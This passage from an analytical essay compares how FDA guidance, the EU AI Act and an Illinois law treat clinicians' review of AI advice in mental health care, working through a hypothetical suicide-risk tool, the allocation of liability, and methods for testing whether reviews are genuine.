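4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

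Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. A company in the United States can therefore avoid regulation partly by making it possible for a human to review the software's advice, whereas in the EU, companies that are already regulated must make this review possible.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the review criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the data the software uses, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it, including the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and which data are missing.

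In one of the FDA guidance's examples, a program ranks depression treatments for a patient by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The decision is not urgent, the clinician has the time and training to assess the studies, and the program shows which facts it took from the patient's record. The FDA still considers the program a device because it does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings from drug labels. A similar program for chemotherapy that provides all of this is exempt.

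Access to the studies makes a review possible, but clinicians who have no time to judge a single prediction are unlikely to read them.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA's definition of automation bias covers commission and omission errors. The agency argues that urgency increases the bias because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the review criterion. This is reasonable, but time does not guarantee a proper review. The physicians given faulty ChatGPT advice had more than 12 minutes per patient.

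On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 version of the guidance. The new version moved the limit on urgent decisions from the criterion that software must not direct a clinician's judgement to the review criterion. The National Law Review reported that some of the old wording remained, and the FDA removed leftover references in a correction on 29 January.

Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so software for urgent decisions is still regulated after this change. The reason for regulating it is now that nobody has time to check its advice. The guidance still does not define how urgent a decision must be.

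Software that produces a single recommendation does not meet the criterion about directing judgement. Under the revised guidance, however, the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance does not explain how the FDA will decide that only one option is appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

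### Review and approval in Illinois

Illinois regulates the therapist instead of the product. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI do any of the following:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
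- detect emotions or mental states.

A therapist's review affects whether the use of AI is lawful only for recommendations and treatment plans, so emotion detection is unlawful even if a therapist checks the results. The professional is fully responsible for the system's output, and clients must receive written notice and give consent before AI is used with recorded or transcribed sessions.

The Illinois law does not define what a review must involve, so a therapist who approves a treatment plan after a two-second glance might comply. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits apply to psychologists but not to psychiatrists.

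### One suicide-risk tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a tool called Lantern to outpatient clinics in Hamburg and Chicago. It searches patients' records and estimates each person's chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. If the estimate is 2% or more, a pop-up at the next appointment recommends an assessment and lists the main reasons. The clinician can dismiss it.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to this version and two variations.

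| Version | EU AI Act | FDA guidance | Illinois law (for a psychologist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk within 30 days, from records | High-risk as a medical device, from August 2028 | Unclear | Allowed with review and approval |
| Risk within 24 hours, from records | Same | Device | Same |
| Adds despair detected from the voice | Possibly high-risk as emotion recognition, from December 2027 | Device | Prohibited |

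The FDA's position on the first version is unclear because the guidance has no example about suicide, though it has two similar examples about heart disease. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts cardiovascular events from a few routine measurements, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It also does not intend to enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A 30-day forecast is closer to the transplant example, but Lantern's pop-up prompts the clinician to act during the appointment. The FDA also regulates alerts for life-threatening conditions such as stroke and sepsis, and might treat suicide risk the same way.

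To meet the review criterion, the company would have to give clinicians its validation results. Clinicians would then learn how few flagged patients later attempt suicide, which would help them interpret the flag.

In Hamburg, the company would have to explain Lantern's limits, address automation bias and let clinicians override the flag. But if the company had sold the first copy in July 2028 and never significantly changed the design, a private clinic could still buy Lantern in 2035 without these protections.

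In Chicago, the psychologist would probably satisfy the review requirement by deciding whether to carry out the assessment, because nothing happens to the patient before that decision. If Lantern also sent flagged patients messages about coping with suicidal thoughts, it would be communicating with them therapeutically, which the law forbids.

The three sets of rules do little for a patient whom Lantern fails to flag. The FDA mentions omission errors, but its review criterion and the Illinois approval rule both concern recommendations the software makes, and without a flag there is no recommendation to review.

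### Responsible on paper, deferential in practice

Madeira and colleagues argue that psychiatrists can remain formally responsible for decisions while deferring to the software in practice. If a patient says that their suicidal thoughts are getting worse but the tool rates the risk as low, the psychiatrist might give the patient's account less weight. The record would still show that a human made the decision.

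Fear of blame can push a clinician towards following the tool or towards avoiding it. Let *q* be the clinician's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, *F* the blame for following wrong advice and *O* the blame for overriding right advice. A clinician who only wanted to minimise blame would override the advice when *qF* is greater than (1 − *q*)*O*, or

*q* > *O* ÷ (*O* + *F*).

If both mistakes brought equal blame, this clinician would override any advice they thought was more than 50% likely to be wrong. That threshold would rise to 75% if overriding correct advice brought three times as much blame as following wrong advice, so the clinician would follow advice they thought was 70% likely to be wrong. If following wrong advice brought three times as much blame instead, the threshold would fall to 25%, and they would override advice they thought was 70% likely to be correct.

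There is little direct evidence that this happens in psychiatry, as Madeira and colleagues acknowledge. They cite an Italian survey that did not concern AI, in which most of the 254 psychiatrists reported practising defensively because of legal pressure. Defensive practice was more common among women and among younger and less experienced psychiatrists. Having faced a complaint was not the main difference between those who practised defensively and those who did not. Still, clinicians interviewed about other tools have worried that they could face lawsuits or coroners' questions if they did not act on advice.

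Data-protection law may give hospitals another reason to keep a reviewer who adds little. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, discusses the EU right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. That right would normally not apply if a clinician approved the decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A court might reason similarly about a risk score that clinicians almost always follow, although a medical decision differs from a loan.

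### Who is liable when a patient is harmed

The AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not decide who must compensate a patient. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including when it causes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive does not cover a hospital that uses a sound product badly or a psychiatrist who follows it carelessly. Those cases depend on national law, because in 2025 the Commission listed a proposed directive on fault and AI for withdrawal.

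A psychiatrist who follows a tool that complies with the AI Act can therefore still be negligent, and one who overrides it can still have given good care. Madeira and colleagues compare several ways to assign liability:

| Approach | Who is responsible | Likely effect on clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The clinician is less at fault after reasonably relying on a validated system | May encourage over-reliance |
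| Deviance | The clinician remains fully responsible, because AI is only a tool | May encourage defensive practice |
| No-fault | Insurance or a fund compensates the patient | Less need to prove individual fault, but weaker deterrence |
| Layered | Each party answers for what it controls | Clinicians answer for their judgement about the patient |

One proposal is to divide responsibility in layers. Developers would answer for design and validation, and hospitals for local testing, training and monitoring. If a hospital forced its staff to use an opaque suicide-risk tool that it had never tested locally, the psychiatrist would not bear all the blame for a death. This is not current law, but it fits the evidence that clinicians often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. A hospital that tests the tool on its own patients has a better chance of finding its errors.

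### What review duties still achieve

Even a weak duty to review has some value because it makes someone answerable for the decision. The therapist in Illinois cannot blame the computer for a treatment plan that harms a client. In the EU, clinicians must be able to override the advice, which also gives them some support when they reject it, because the law expects that they sometimes will.

Disclosure may be the larger benefit of these laws. The Danish psychologists who tried PrISM received no accuracy figures, and clinicians in Washington could not see the facts behind a suicide-risk flag. Rules that require or reward disclosing such information help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, even if nobody reads the information during an appointment.

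Patients gain less from these rules. According to van Kolfschooten, the AI Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions excludes decisions made with medical devices. That right would therefore not give the Danish patients the explanations they overwhelmingly wanted.

A stronger alternative would make the institution prove that its oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a 2022 proposal by Green that would require an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system and get democratic approval for it. For a hospital, this would mean showing, before buying a tool, that clinicians make better decisions with it than without it.

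### How to tell whether a review is real

The Vanderbilt trial showed that a signature or a click is poor evidence of a review. The share of recommendations that clinicians override is not much better, because it does not show whether they rejected the incorrect ones. A better test would be to mix known errors into a set of recommendations and count how many incorrect and correct ones each clinician rejects.

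A hospital could run this test with invented patients, so that no planted error affects a real patient. It could repeat the test at the end of a busy clinic, since people may review more carefully when they know they are being tested.

Records from ordinary use would provide further evidence. If a treatment plan takes two minutes to read and clinicians usually approve it in five seconds, they are not reading it. The hospital could also check whether clinicians opened the patient's notes before deciding, and ask an independent clinician to reassess a random sample of patients whose recommendations were approved or rejected.

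Madeira and colleagues want clinicians making high-stakes decisions to record why they followed or overrode the advice. They also want hospitals to give clinicians protected time for these reviews and to keep the paperwork short.

The FDA already says that developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the review criterion. The agency could ask them to include wrong recommendations in those tests and report how many the clinicians caught.
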